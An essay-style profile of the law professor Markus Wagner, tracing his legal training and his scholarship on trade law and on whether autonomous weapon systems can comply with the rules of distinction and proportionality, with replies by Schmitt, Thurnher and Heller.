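# Markus Wagner: a career in international trade law and the law of autonomous weapons

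## Legal training in Germany, the United States and Israel, 2002 to 2009

Markus Wagner is a professor of law at the University of Wollongong in Australia who works mainly on international economic law, the law of trade and investment between states. Their university profile lists "weaponised trade" and the regulation of cultivated meat among their current subjects. Wagner appears in debates about artificial intelligence because of a second line of research, on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. They published an article on these weapons in 2011, a book chapter in 2012 and a long article, *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, in 2014. All three deal with whether such weapons are compatible with the law of armed conflict. The notes to *Out of the loop* (2013), an article with an author at the US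 Naval War College, list the 2011 article among the works to consult on that question.

### Giessen, Heidelberg and New York

Wagner studied law at the University of Giessen and passed the first state examination there in 2002. German law students traditionally finish their course with this examination, which the state conducts together with the universities, rather than with a bachelor's degree. Anyone who wants to become a judge, prosecutor or attorney then completes about two years of supervised practical training and takes a second state examination. The universities of Wollongong and Miami list only the first examination among Wagner's degrees, and both describe it as the equivalent of a J.D., the professional degree of American law schools. The equivalence is rough, because a J.D. graduate can take the bar examination without first completing practical training.

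In 2005 Wagner added a master's degree in international law, the *Magister Juris Internationalis*, also from Giessen. By then they had spent three years at a research institute in Heidelberg, the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law.

*The ICC and its Jurisdiction* (2003), an article of about a hundred pages under the name Markus Wagner, appeared in the 2003 volume of a yearbook of United Nations law edited by two of the institute's directors. The article has no biographical note, so it is attributed to him here because the name, institute and year match closely. It concerns the International Criminal Court, the permanent court that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Wagner began with the calls to prosecute Israelis there over a military operation in Palestinian cities in the spring of 2002, and answered that these calls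 either misunderstood the basis of the court's jurisdiction or were politically motivated. The court's statute entered into force on 1 July 2002, after the operation had ended.

Most of the article then explains which crimes, people and places fall under the court's jurisdiction, and from what date. Wagner welcomed the inclusion of the war crime of launching an attack that does disproportionate harm to civilians, but cited a warning by the German international lawyer Michael Bothe that the balancing of values it requires is "virtually impossible" in practice. Eight years later, in his first article on autonomous weapons, Wagner presented the same balancing as one of the main obstacles.

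During the Heidelberg years Wagner also served as legal counsel at Germany's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in New York. A permanent mission is a country's embassy to the UN, and its lawyers advise the diplomats on treaties and draft resolutions. Wagner's biographies do not give exact dates for the posting or describe his work there. His 2003 article discusses German votes in the Security Council. In June of that year Germany, France and Syria abstained when the Council renewed the immunity of certain peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. In August Germany, France and Mexico abstained over a similar clause for a force in Liberia. The German delegate objected that the second clause went far beyond the first. Wagner agreed, because it excluded the courts of other countries as well as the international one, but he doubted the French delegate's further claim that the clause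 violated international law.

### Stanford, Jerusalem and Brussels

Wagner graduated from Stanford Law School in 2006, but the record is inconsistent about which degree he received. The text of his Wollongong profile gives it as an LL.M. (Master of Laws), the usual one-year degree for lawyers who trained abroad, while the list of degrees on the same page gives it as a JSM (Master of the Science of Law). The University of Miami School of Law's page, *Markus Wagner*, also lists "J.S.M. 2006".

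The Conversation and Periscope's *Markus Wagner* list the degree as an LL.M., but their wording is so close to Wollongong's that all three probably come from one text. The J.S.M. is therefore slightly better supported, since two employers include it in formal lists of degrees. Only a record from Stanford would settle which degree he received.

After Stanford, Wagner went to Jerusalem to clerk for Aharon Barak, then President of the Supreme Court of Israel. A law clerk is a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, who works for one judge for a limited period, researching points of law and helping to prepare judgments. The job is short but prestigious, because a clerk sees how a court reaches its decisions before it publishes them. Barak led the court from 1995 to 2006 and became one of the best-known writers on proportionality in constitutional law, a test that German courts had done much to develop.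 A judge applying the test asks whether a law that limits a right serves a proper aim, limits the right no more than necessary, and achieves enough to justify the harm to the person affected. The law of war has a narrower rule of the same name, which is easily confused with this test.

In 2007 Wagner joined the Brussels office of WilmerHale, an American law firm. International firms keep offices in Brussels largely because it is the seat of the European Commission, which conducts the European Union's trade policy and enforces its competition rules. The biographies give no details of Wagner's practice, which ended when he took up a post at the University of Miami on 1 January 2009. Miami's page described him as a doctoral candidate at the University of Frankfurt, but the Wollongong list of his degrees includes no doctorate.

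### The law of trade and the law of war

In *Professor Markus Wagner Publishes Article, Work Appears in Encyclopedia* (2015), the University of Miami described Wagner's recent scholarship under two headings, international economic law and the compatibility of autonomous weapons with international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that limit how war is fought.

International economic law governs how states may treat foreign goods, services and capital. Much of it consists of treaties, including the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can bring complaints against one another. In a typical dispute, a government bars a foreign food on public health grounds, while the exporting country suspects that the real purpose is to protect local farmers. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the importing state must justify its measure scientifically.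 *From Control to Communication*, an article on science and world trade law, argues that this apparently neutral appeal to science makes the treaty harder to interpret. *Re-Conceptualizing the Role of Science in International Trade Disputes* criticizes trade law for making science the final test for distinguishing disguised protectionism from legitimate regulation, and compares WTO case law with what psychology suggests about using science in that way. At Miami, Wagner worked on this problem and on the wider question of how much freedom to regulate governments keep after signing trade and investment treaties.

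IHL applies only where there is an armed conflict. Cullen (2017) explains in *Characterization of Remote Warfare Under IHL* that the test comes from two articles shared by all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 2 covers declared war and any other armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies that a war exists, and article 3 sets a minimum of protection for conflicts within a state. The rules bind both sides, regardless of which was right to fight. In his book chapter *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, Wagner (2012) describes the field as a tension between military necessity and humanity, and sees a drift towards humanity in its change of name from the law of war to the law of armed conflict and then to international humanitarian law.

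The two rules that matter most for autonomous weapons are distinction and proportionality. Both are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under the general rule of distinction in article 48, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Sorting people and things into these categories is hard. Under article 52, an object is military if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An arms depot qualifies by its nature, and a mountain pass may qualify by its location. A school becomes a target by use if soldiers fight from it, or by purpose if they are about to. A bridge may carry commuters and military supplies at the same time. If it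 is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are.

In a footnote to the 2003 article, Wagner compared article 52 with a new US Defense Department instruction for military commissions. The instruction left out the word "definite" before "military advantage" and extended the definition of a military objective to objects that sustain a war effort, which Wagner thought could include power and water supplies.

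Neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I, but the principle of distinction still binds them as customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states consistently follow a practice and accept it as obligatory. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice included distinction among the "intransgressible" principles of that law.

IHL allows some attacks that will kill civilians. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If an ammunition store stands beside a block of flats, for example, the commander has to estimate the harm to the residents and the military advantage of destroying the ammunition, then judge whether the harm would be excessive relative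 to that advantage. Article 57 also requires those planning the attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive, and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances rule it out.

The test depends on what the attacker could expect before the attack. A raid may therefore have been lawful even if it killed far more people than the commander had reason to foresee, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

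Lawyers have argued for decades over the word "excessive". William Fenrick pointed out in 1982 that civilian losses and military advantage are different kinds of quantities, so they cannot be equated exactly. W. Hays Parks found the proportionality principle so vague that it would apply only to conduct amounting to a direct attack on civilians, a reading that Yoram Dinstein opposes. Antonio Cassese wanted an objective standard. In his 2012 chapter, Wagner grants that such a standard may have been desirable but finds no basis for it in the text of article 51. He also rejects the suggestion that the harm must be *clearly* disproportionate, because the protocol does not contain that word. On his reading, commanders have limited discretion, and whether the harm is excessive depends on the particular attack.

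The chapter cites HCJ 769/02, the 2006 judgment of Israel's Supreme Court on targeted killing, as authority that proportionality applies in armed conflict. The case concerned the state's practice of killing suspected militants whom it had singled out in advance. The court declined to rule the practice lawful or unlawful as a whole and required each case to be judged separately, including the expected harm to bystanders. Barak wrote the leading opinion. Wagner graduated from Stanford the same year and then began their clerkship, but no biography of Wagner connects them with the case.

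Trade law and IHL both require someone to weigh interests that have no common unit, such as public health against open markets, or the lives of residents against the loss of an ammunition store. Wagner's biographies list both fields without explaining why he combined them, so the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other. The conditions for making these judgments also differ. A WTO panel spends many months reviewing a measure a government has already adopted, with written submissions and expert advice. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who have to judge before it starts, sometimes within minutes, on whatever information they have.

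## Miami and the first work on autonomous weapons, 2009 to 2013

Wagner was an associate professor of law at Miami from January 2009 until May 2016. The first dated sign of Wagner's interest in autonomous weapons is a seminar talk at Oxford two years into that appointment, *The Battlefield from Afar* (Wagner, 2011), about whether independently operating weapons are compatible with the law of armed conflict. The talk was part of a series for Hilary term, which runs from January to March. Footnotes in Wagner's later book chapter fit that date, as they show that Wagner consulted a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned aircraft on 13 January 2011 and two more documents on military robots at the start of February.

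*Taking Humans Out of the Loop*, Wagner's first article on the subject, came out the same year in the University of Tasmania's *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. The "loop" is the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, and a weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person directs it to. The article appeared in a special edition on the law of unmanned vehicles, which Gogarty and Robinson, in *Unmanned vehicles*, introduced as a set of responses to an earlier survey by Brendan Gogarty and Meredith Hagger. The contributors wrote on varied subjects. Philip Alston, who had investigated targeted killing for the United Nations, wrote about robots and human rights, while Gogarty's *Unmanned Vehicles, Surveillance Saturation and Prisons of the Mind* dealt with governments that watch their own citizens from the air.

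Neither Wagner's biographies nor the chapter explains why he turned to weapons law. The special edition gave him an opportunity to write about it, but nothing shows whether its editors approached him or he approached them. Other people at Miami were interested in robots. A colleague announced the chapter in *Wagner on Robotic Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2013), a blog post that also advertised We Robot, a conference due to return to Coral Gables, the university's home, in 2014. Wagner had already been working on the subject for two years by then, so the post doesn't explain why he took it up.

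### Three kinds of unmanned weapon

The chapter, *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, has a copyright date of 2012 and appears in Dan Saxon's edited volume on new military technology. It begins with the spread of drones. The US military had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,000 a decade later, and its annual spending on them rose from $667 million in 2001 to $3.9 billion in 2012. People still decided when these aircraft fired, but the Pentagon's 2009 roadmap called for progress towards "a high level of autonomous tactical behavior". Wagner examined whether such weapons could comply with existing law.

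Wagner sorts unmanned weapons by when a person makes the decisions. With a remotely operated system, such as the Predator or Reaper drone, an operator controls the mission, usually over a satellite link, and decides whether to attack, so it is clear who fired if something goes wrong. An automated system has no operator while it is in use. People load the data beforehand, and the weapon then reacts to set cues, as a sentry gun does when it detects an intruder. Wagner's early examples are the V-1 and V-2, which Germany fired at Britain in the Second World War. With an autonomous system, nobody specifies the object to attack. The system finds and identifies targets itself, and its software determines whether, when and how to attack them.

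According to the chapter, no armed force had used an autonomous weapon of this kind in combat. Wagner repeated the three-part division in *Beyond the Drone Debate* (2012), a short piece for the American Society of International Law. He added that an autonomous weapon can also work by remote control or automatically, depending on the circumstances, so the three labels describe ways of using a machine more than types of machine.

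The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons is also hard to maintain. In November 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself, even if a supervisor can override it. By that definition, the Aegis and Patriot missile defence systems, which American forces had used for years, were autonomous. They would fit about as well under Wagner's description of automated weapons, which detect the threat they are designed to counter and then fire. Anyone who argues that autonomous weapons are nearly always unlawful has to say which definition they are using, because the Pentagon's includes missile defences that few people would want to give up.

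### Distinction and the boys at the gate

Wagner was fairly optimistic that autonomous weapons could follow the rule of distinction, which forbids aiming at civilians. Some weapons could already compare a target's shape and dimensions with stored data and attack once enough features matched. He called this matching mechanical and expected it to become accurate enough for certain types of target soon. People are harder to classify than tanks, because an outline does not show whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting.

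The chapter adapts its main illustration from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello. A unit on a counter-insurgency operation receives a false tip that insurgents are hiding in a house. The villagers carry the kirpan, a Sikh ceremonial dagger, for purely religious reasons. As the soldiers are about to enter the compound, some boys wearing kirpans run after a ball that one of them has kicked towards the gate. Their father realises what is happening. He screams at the boys to stay away, in a language the soldiers do not understand, and heads for the gate to protect them.

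A machine that added up visible features might detect two armed figures approaching fast, with an agitated third behind them. Each observation would be accurate, but the scene is harmless because the dagger is a religious object, the boys are playing and the father is afraid for them. Wagner expected a human to see this and thought it far beyond the robots of the time. The chapter mentions other people whom a machine might mistake for fighters, such as children forced to carry weapons or a man with a rifle for hunting or protection. Wagner uses the rifle to argue against John Canning's proposal that armed robots target only weapons and never people, because the machine would still need to determine why the man was carrying it.

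The story at the gate is a weaker argument against autonomous weapons than it looks. The presumption of civilian status would also apply to a machine's attacks, and Wagner accepts that the software would have to abort an attack when it registered uncertainty. A machine could therefore comply with the law without understanding the father, provided that it detected the uncertainty and held its fire. It could also wait longer than a frightened soldier, since it has no life to lose. The real danger is a machine that treats a blade and a running figure as proof and so registers no uncertainty. Engineers can test for that fault before the weapon is deployed, though trials can't cover every village where it might be used.

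### Proportionality and the general

Wagner's argument from proportionality is stronger, because nobody can say in the abstract how much civilian harm is "excessive". A pilot or drone operator decides this for one attack, based on the facts of that attack. If the weapon is autonomous, the people who write its software have to decide it for attacks that have not happened yet.

According to Wagner, the software would have to put a value on the military advantage, set a tolerable level of civilian loss, and relate the two. It would have to do this both when choosing a target and when choosing a weapon, since a less harmful weapon might achieve the same result. It would also have to follow changes in orders during a war. International forces in Afghanistan, for example, changed their conduct considerably after strikes on civilians and pressure from the Afghan government. If important information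 was missing, the system would have to call off the mission or ask a human, a safeguard that Wagner takes from the engineers Tony Gillespie and Robin West.

Even a perfect programmer would not know whose judgement to copy, because even a senior officer's reading of the law may be debatable. Wagner takes an example from *Wired for War*, P. W. Singer's 2009 book on military robots. A high-ranking general in an office on another continent watched two hours of streamed video of a compound where insurgents were coming and going with their weapons in plain view and civilians were also present. The general ordered the compound destroyed, reasoning that the civilians could see the insurgents and should have known that it had become a legitimate target. Wagner considers this reading of the law debatable at the very least.

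The example also counts against human commanders. The general had ample time, good pictures and presumably access to legal advice, and still reached a conclusion that Wagner doubts. A machine with a stricter rule might have spared the compound. The story does support a worry about scale, because the same mistake in software could recur wherever an army uses the weapon, rather than destroying a single compound.

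Wagner concludes from the two rules together that fully autonomous weapons are lawful only where the target is remote, the risk to civilians is minimal, and the attacker is certain of both at the start of the mission. This rules out the great majority of operations, especially in towns. The abstract in the colleague's blog post goes further and claims that in the few lawful situations autonomous weapons offer no benefit over existing ones.

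Wagner does not propose a treaty to ban the weapons, but in the same volume David Akerson argues for prohibiting offensive ones, by analogy with the ban on blinding weapons. Wagner ends his chapter by asking whether machines should be allowed to kill people at all, a question he leaves for later work. His analysis was still useful to people who wanted a treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the chapter on its website.

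### What depends on the technology of 2012

Wagner qualifies most of his claims about what machines can do with phrases like "at this stage", and those claims are now dated. Image recognition was poor in 2012 compared with a few years later, and a current system might easily tell a dagger from a stick where one from 2012 could not. Judging why a man carries a rifle is harder, but Wagner gives no reason in the chapter why a machine could never do it as well as a tired soldier.

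The claims about proportionality are more durable. A better sensor can improve the estimate of how many people are on a bridge, but it cannot determine how many of their lives destroying the bridge is worth. Wagner suspected that this problem would last beyond the foreseeable future, and faster computers would not solve it.

Part of the proportionality argument is nevertheless about old software. Wagner reasons that computers handle quantities well and qualities badly, so a rule without a formula is hard to translate into code. That was a fair description of programs in which an engineer writes out each rule. Systems that learn from examples can make judgements for which nobody has written a formula, so the lack of a formula is no longer a decisive objection. It is still a serious problem that experts disagree about cases such as the general's compound, because engineers who wanted to train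 or test a system on that case would need to know whether the strike was lawful. A government could settle the matter for its own forces by choosing a very cautious standard, though its allies and enemies might choose others.

### Schmitt and Thurnher's reply

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught international law at the US Naval War College, defended autonomous weapons in *Out of the loop*. They cite Wagner's 2011 article in their notes but argue mainly against *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic judged fully autonomous weapons incompatible with IHL and called for a ban.

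Schmitt and Thurnher begin their reply by distinguishing weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use to commit a crime. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was illegal, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher put most autonomous weapons in the same position as the Scud. Even one that could not tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or operate from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes. A weapon designed to hunt people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell soldiers from civilians.

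Schmitt and Thurnher are closer to Wagner on this point than their tone suggests, since Wagner also allows attacks on remote targets. But he considers this permission so narrow that the weapons would be useless. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that remote control has military drawbacks, because an enemy can jam the satellite link, a single Predator may need more than fifty people to run it, and future combat may be too fast for human operators. They mention an unmanned American vessel, then under development, that would track submarines for up to 90 days, although the first version would need human approval to attack. The open ocean is about as far from civilians as a battlefield can be, and a weapon that could work there without a radio link would have an obvious use, so the claim that autonomous weapons add nothing in such places looks wrong.

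On distinction, Schmitt and Thurnher answer that sensors can do far more than match shapes. They can measure an object's speed, identify its engine and material, and pick up its radio signals, and an attacker who has such sensors must use them if civilians may be near. Humans also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and destroyed them. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the law may not require more of a machine than of a person.

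These cases are good evidence about aircraft, whose height and course can be measured, but weaker evidence about the boys at the gate. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that software for recognising gestures and intentions was in its infancy. For doubtful cases, they propose that the system calculate the likelihood that a target is lawful, lowering it if the person is the size of a child and raising it if the person carries a weapon. In Wagner's village, those two adjustments would work against each other, and the machine's decision would depend on the level of doubt at which the programmer had told it to stop.

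They call a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had yet moved beyond the design stage. They also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Under article 57, a commander must use a human-controlled weapon if it would do less harm to civilians without sacrificing military advantage. But if the autonomous weapon would do less harm, a ban would force the commander to use the more harmful one. This is a strong argument against a ban on all such weapons, provided that some of them turn out to harm fewer civilians than human-controlled weapons do, which in 2013 was still a prediction. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Australia had spent a decade rejecting proposals for new legal rules as "premature".

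Schmitt and Thurnher divide the proportionality calculation into estimating civilian harm and assessing military advantage. Military planners already routinely estimate civilian harm, taking into account the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside, and a computer could do the same. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a command post is worth more at the start than when the enemy is close to defeat, even if the attack would kill five civilians in either case.

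They propose that, before launch, a person decide the greatest civilian loss that destroying a certain kind of target could justify. The weapon would attack only if its own estimate did not exceed that limit. For an enemy tank in a high-intensity war, they think a limit of one civilian would generally be reasonable. Later systems might raise the limit themselves for a concentration of tanks or a tank heading towards the front, and operators could revise it remotely. If the fighting had eased so much that destroying a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander would not deploy a weapon with a fixed limit.

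Schmitt and Thurnher accept much of what Wagner says about machines. They doubt that software will soon assess military advantage well on its own, and for the immediate future they leave the proportionality decision to the people who launch and program the weapon. They disagree with Wagner about whether a judgement made that early can satisfy the law. They think it can, because the law requires commanders to be reasonable and has never required exactness.

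Much then depends on how long the weapon operates alone. A commander who sends it against a known column of tanks in the desert, an hour's flight away, can judge roughly the attack that will take place, but one who releases it to search for days along a moving front has to judge attacks that nobody can yet foresee. On Wagner's reading, the rule has to be applied to each attack. Revising the ceiling remotely would help, but the link may be jammed, which is one of Schmitt and Thurnher's own reasons for wanting weapons that can fight without one. A weapon that has lost contact can only follow its last instructions. Its ceiling would have to be very low, perhaps zero, to be safe in every situation the weapon might meet, and that would largely confine it to the deserts and open seas where Wagner already thought it lawful.

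## The 2014 article on responsibility, ethics and the decision to go to war

Wagner's 54-page article *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* appeared in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law* in 2014. He repeats the earlier conclusion that, with the technology of the time, autonomous weapons could comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality in only a very narrow set of situations. He then asks who would be responsible for a war crime involving such a weapon, whether using one would be ethical, and whether owning them would make governments more willing to go to war.

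Wagner opens the article with Theodor Meron, a former president of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who said in 2000 that he hoped the law would make combat more humane. The article's title reverses that hope. Wagner had already used it, with a different subtitle, for a 2012 conference talk announced in We Robot's *Markus Wagner on “The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law”* (2012). In 2014 Wagner presented the work on a panel in Washington and at a workshop of the military academy at West Point and the US Naval War College, where Schmitt and Thurnher taught. Lectures in Hamburg and Giessen followed in 2015, and a talk in Lima in 2018.

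### Who answers for the weapon

Courts have punished soldiers at the front more often than their superiors, and in Wagner's view the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials only partly changed this. An autonomous weapon removes the soldier at the front. Wagner sees a paradox here, because the independence that defines the weapon also makes it hard to find anyone to blame. Militaries also plan to have one team of operators supervise a large force instead of a single vehicle, which makes blame harder to assign because an operator may have no time to check an attack before it happens.

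Wagner leaves aside malfunctions and sabotage, which can affect any weapon, and weapons that disobey specific instructions, which would be unlawful anyway. The hard case is a weapon whose code runs as written and produces an attack that nobody foresaw. Wagner's own example is a weapon that shoots soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, perhaps because its programmers thought guarding them would cost too much or wanted to frighten onlookers. This fits the hard case badly, because a programmer who wrote that instruction meant the result, and a court would know whom to hold responsible.

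Wagner rules out prosecuting the machine. Criminal law in most countries requires moral agency, which a weapon lacks, and a court cannot deter or punish something that cannot suffer. Switching off one machine would leave the same code running in all the others, and Wagner thinks an army probably wouldn't shut down the whole fleet because of the cost. That is doubtful, since air forces do ground whole fleets after a crash. But grounding a fleet is a safety measure and does not settle who is to blame.

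A programmer who deliberately wrote code to kill civilians would be easy to hold responsible. Otherwise, according to Wagner, a prosecutor would have to show negligence. That is difficult if the weapon makes discretionary choices on a changing battlefield, because it may do things that no programmer could predict. Its code may also come from several sources and behave unexpectedly once combined, or react differently depending on which sensor supplies the data. Wagner considers it difficult but not impossible to hold a programmer responsible. He thinks it may be possible where the weapon does not learn independently from its past behaviour, or where the designers were careless in supervising the development of its discretionary functions.

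The exception for weapons that do not learn is broader than it seems. Engineers can train a system on many examples and then freeze it before deployment, so the version used in combat is the one they tested. A programmer who skipped the tests could hardly escape responsibility by pointing to the machine's independence.

The next candidate for responsibility is the officer who sets the limits of an engagement, whom Wagner calls a natural starting point because these are military tools. A Pentagon directive already required anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Wagner welcomes the rule but objects that an operator cannot completely predict what an autonomous weapon will do. He adds that if its designers made it fully predictable, it would arguably no longer be autonomous, either in the proper sense of the word or under the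 directive's definition. On this argument, an officer could take full responsibility only for a weapon that was not really autonomous.

This argument is weaker than it appears. The directive's definition does not depend on predictability, and it covers missile defences that are largely predictable. Blame does not require complete prediction either. An officer who sends a weapon into a town knowing that it cannot recognise ambulances can be blamed without foreseeing which ambulance it will hit. Wagner's point is strongest for long missions over wide areas, where even a careful officer could not have guessed the circumstances of the attack.

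Wagner separates direct responsibility, for a person's own acts and omissions, from command responsibility, under which superiors answer for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. He worries that the people who plan an operation are now further from the fighting and have less influence over it, and this concern applies especially to commanders. Command responsibility also requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. If the operator and the programmer have committed no crime either, the commander had none to prevent or punish.

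Wagner calls a system in which responsibility disappears like this "organized irresponsibility". To avoid it, Wagner wants states to settle who would be responsible, and under what circumstances, before anyone deploys the weapons.

### The ethical and political case

Wagner finds important ethical reasons, independent of the law, against using autonomous weapons. One is that the weapons separate people from the battlefield physically and psychologically, and also in time, because someone may make the decisive choices long before the attack. Wagner warns that widespread use could dilute personal responsibility so far that it becomes a much weaker deterrent, whether people are deciding about a single mission or about going to war. Wagner also quotes with approval a UN report by the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, who wrote that war often requires common sense and an understanding of other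 people's intentions.

Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, cite this part of the article among their sources for the fear that such weapons will make war more abstract and therefore more likely, and crueller if machines without empathy do the fighting. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) takes a related idea further and suggests that even weapons that strictly comply with IHL could be incompatible with its humanitarian ethos. This objection is more durable than an argument about what machines could do in 2014, because better software would not answer it, but it is also harder to test.

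The political argument is that starting or prolonging a war becomes less risky for the politicians who decide on it if they can fight "by placing robots in harm's way instead of human beings", in Wagner's words as Heller quotes them. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their soldiers may die. But remote control already keeps a drone's operator thousands of miles from danger. Autonomy adds scale, since one team can run many machines, but that is a smaller change than the one from soldiers to drones.

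Wagner recommends a conditional rather than a permanent ban on deploying fully autonomous systems. Before anyone deploys such a system, the country developing it must ascertain that it meets the requirements of international law and that the ethical and political issues have been resolved satisfactorily, "in ways that would generally be supported by the international community". This leaves the developing country to judge its own system, including whether other countries would support its answers.

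### Heller's critique

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Heller, a professor of international law and security in Copenhagen, names Wagner in three notes. Two quote the same passage of the 2014 article, on deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. One of these groups Wagner with critics who think that decision requires a uniquely human grasp of intentions. Wagner fits that group poorly, because the quoted passage describes such situations as "challenging for humans to judge". The third note is the source for the line about robots in harm's way.

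Much of the article surveys psychological research on how badly people judge under pressure. In one experiment, American military cadets were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller also describes real attacks, such as the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed dozens of civilians. The attackers had assumed the building was a Taliban base, and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, although arches are common in the region.

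Heller also reworks a story from Human Rights Watch that closely resembles Wagner's boys at the gate. Children play with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. Heller concedes that a person would recognise play better than a machine, but argues that a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend die is likely to make a terrible mistake.

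This rightly changes the standard of comparison, because a machine only has to do better than the soldiers an army actually has. Heller's evidence about machines is much thinner. It includes a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people, and a security product that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty, but neither test resembles a street battle. Heller accepts that autonomous weapons may not yet comply with the law as well as soldiers do, and might never do so, but expects the technology to improve faster than human judgement.

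Many critics want a person to supervise each attack. Heller replies that supervisors tend to trust machines too much, and that nobody could keep up with a fast-moving swarm. Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and check beforehand that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this away from the noise and fear of combat.

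Certification would partly provide the legal check that Wagner wants before deployment. It shares a problem with Schmitt and Thurnher's preset limits on civilian losses, because in both cases a person decides calmly but without knowing the facts of the attack. This problem matters most for proportionality. Heller concedes that machines would struggle to assess military advantage, but doubts that soldiers do it much better.

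On ethics, Heller answers that distance is a feature of most modern warfare. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows its victims no better than the officer who activates an autonomous weapon does. That officer has also decided to kill, by choosing the kinds of target the weapon will attack. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and few people have thought it unethical for that reason. Compassion cannot prevent killing by mistake, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. These replies weaken the claim that autonomy brings a new kind of dehumanisation, but they do not address Wagner's worry that people who never expect to answer for a killing will take less care to avoid it.

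In a separate section on responsibility, Heller does not mention Wagner and mainly answers Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Heller agrees that nobody can prosecute a machine, and that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without any human being criminally responsible. Heller judges these gaps by whether they are larger than the ones armies already have. For example, a soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, because the crime requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness.

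The number of people involved may even help a prosecutor. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. Even if the officer who activated it knew nothing of the flaw, a court could convict the programmer who tested its recognition software and knew about the flaw of aiding and abetting. An operator who goes on using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance if it happens again. Heller also points out that the Yugoslavia tribunal, in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, did not require prosecutors to identify the subordinates who committed a crime, only to show that they belonged to a unit or group under the commander's control.

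Heller's legal argument is stronger. Wagner looks for negligence by the programmer, but Heller argues that negligence would not be enough to convict a soldier of a war crime either. Wagner's point about shared code is harder to answer, because a software flaw may kill people in many places before anyone notices it, whereas a soldier's mistake happens once. There may be nobody criminally responsible for the first deaths. Heller accepts that the critical question is whether autonomous weapons would make such errors more often than soldiers, but gives no figures that would settle it.

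Heller and Wagner hold similar views on the decision to go to war. Heller writes that the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier to go to war, and he thinks that supporters of this argument understate it. In experiments with the public in two Western countries, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilians killed rose. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, they would weaken that restraint too. Wagner's political argument would therefore become stronger as the weapons got better at obeying the law.

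Heller still rejects a ban on this ground because it would put soldiers in avoidable danger to keep their leaders cautious, and would bind a country defending itself, such as Ukraine, as well as its attacker. The same argument could also be made against high-altitude bombers and sniper rifles. These are good reasons not to base a ban on this argument alone, but they do not reduce the risk that leaders will go to war more readily. The evidence comes largely from democracies, so it is less relevant to governments that voters cannot remove.

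### The UN talks and the weapons in late 2026

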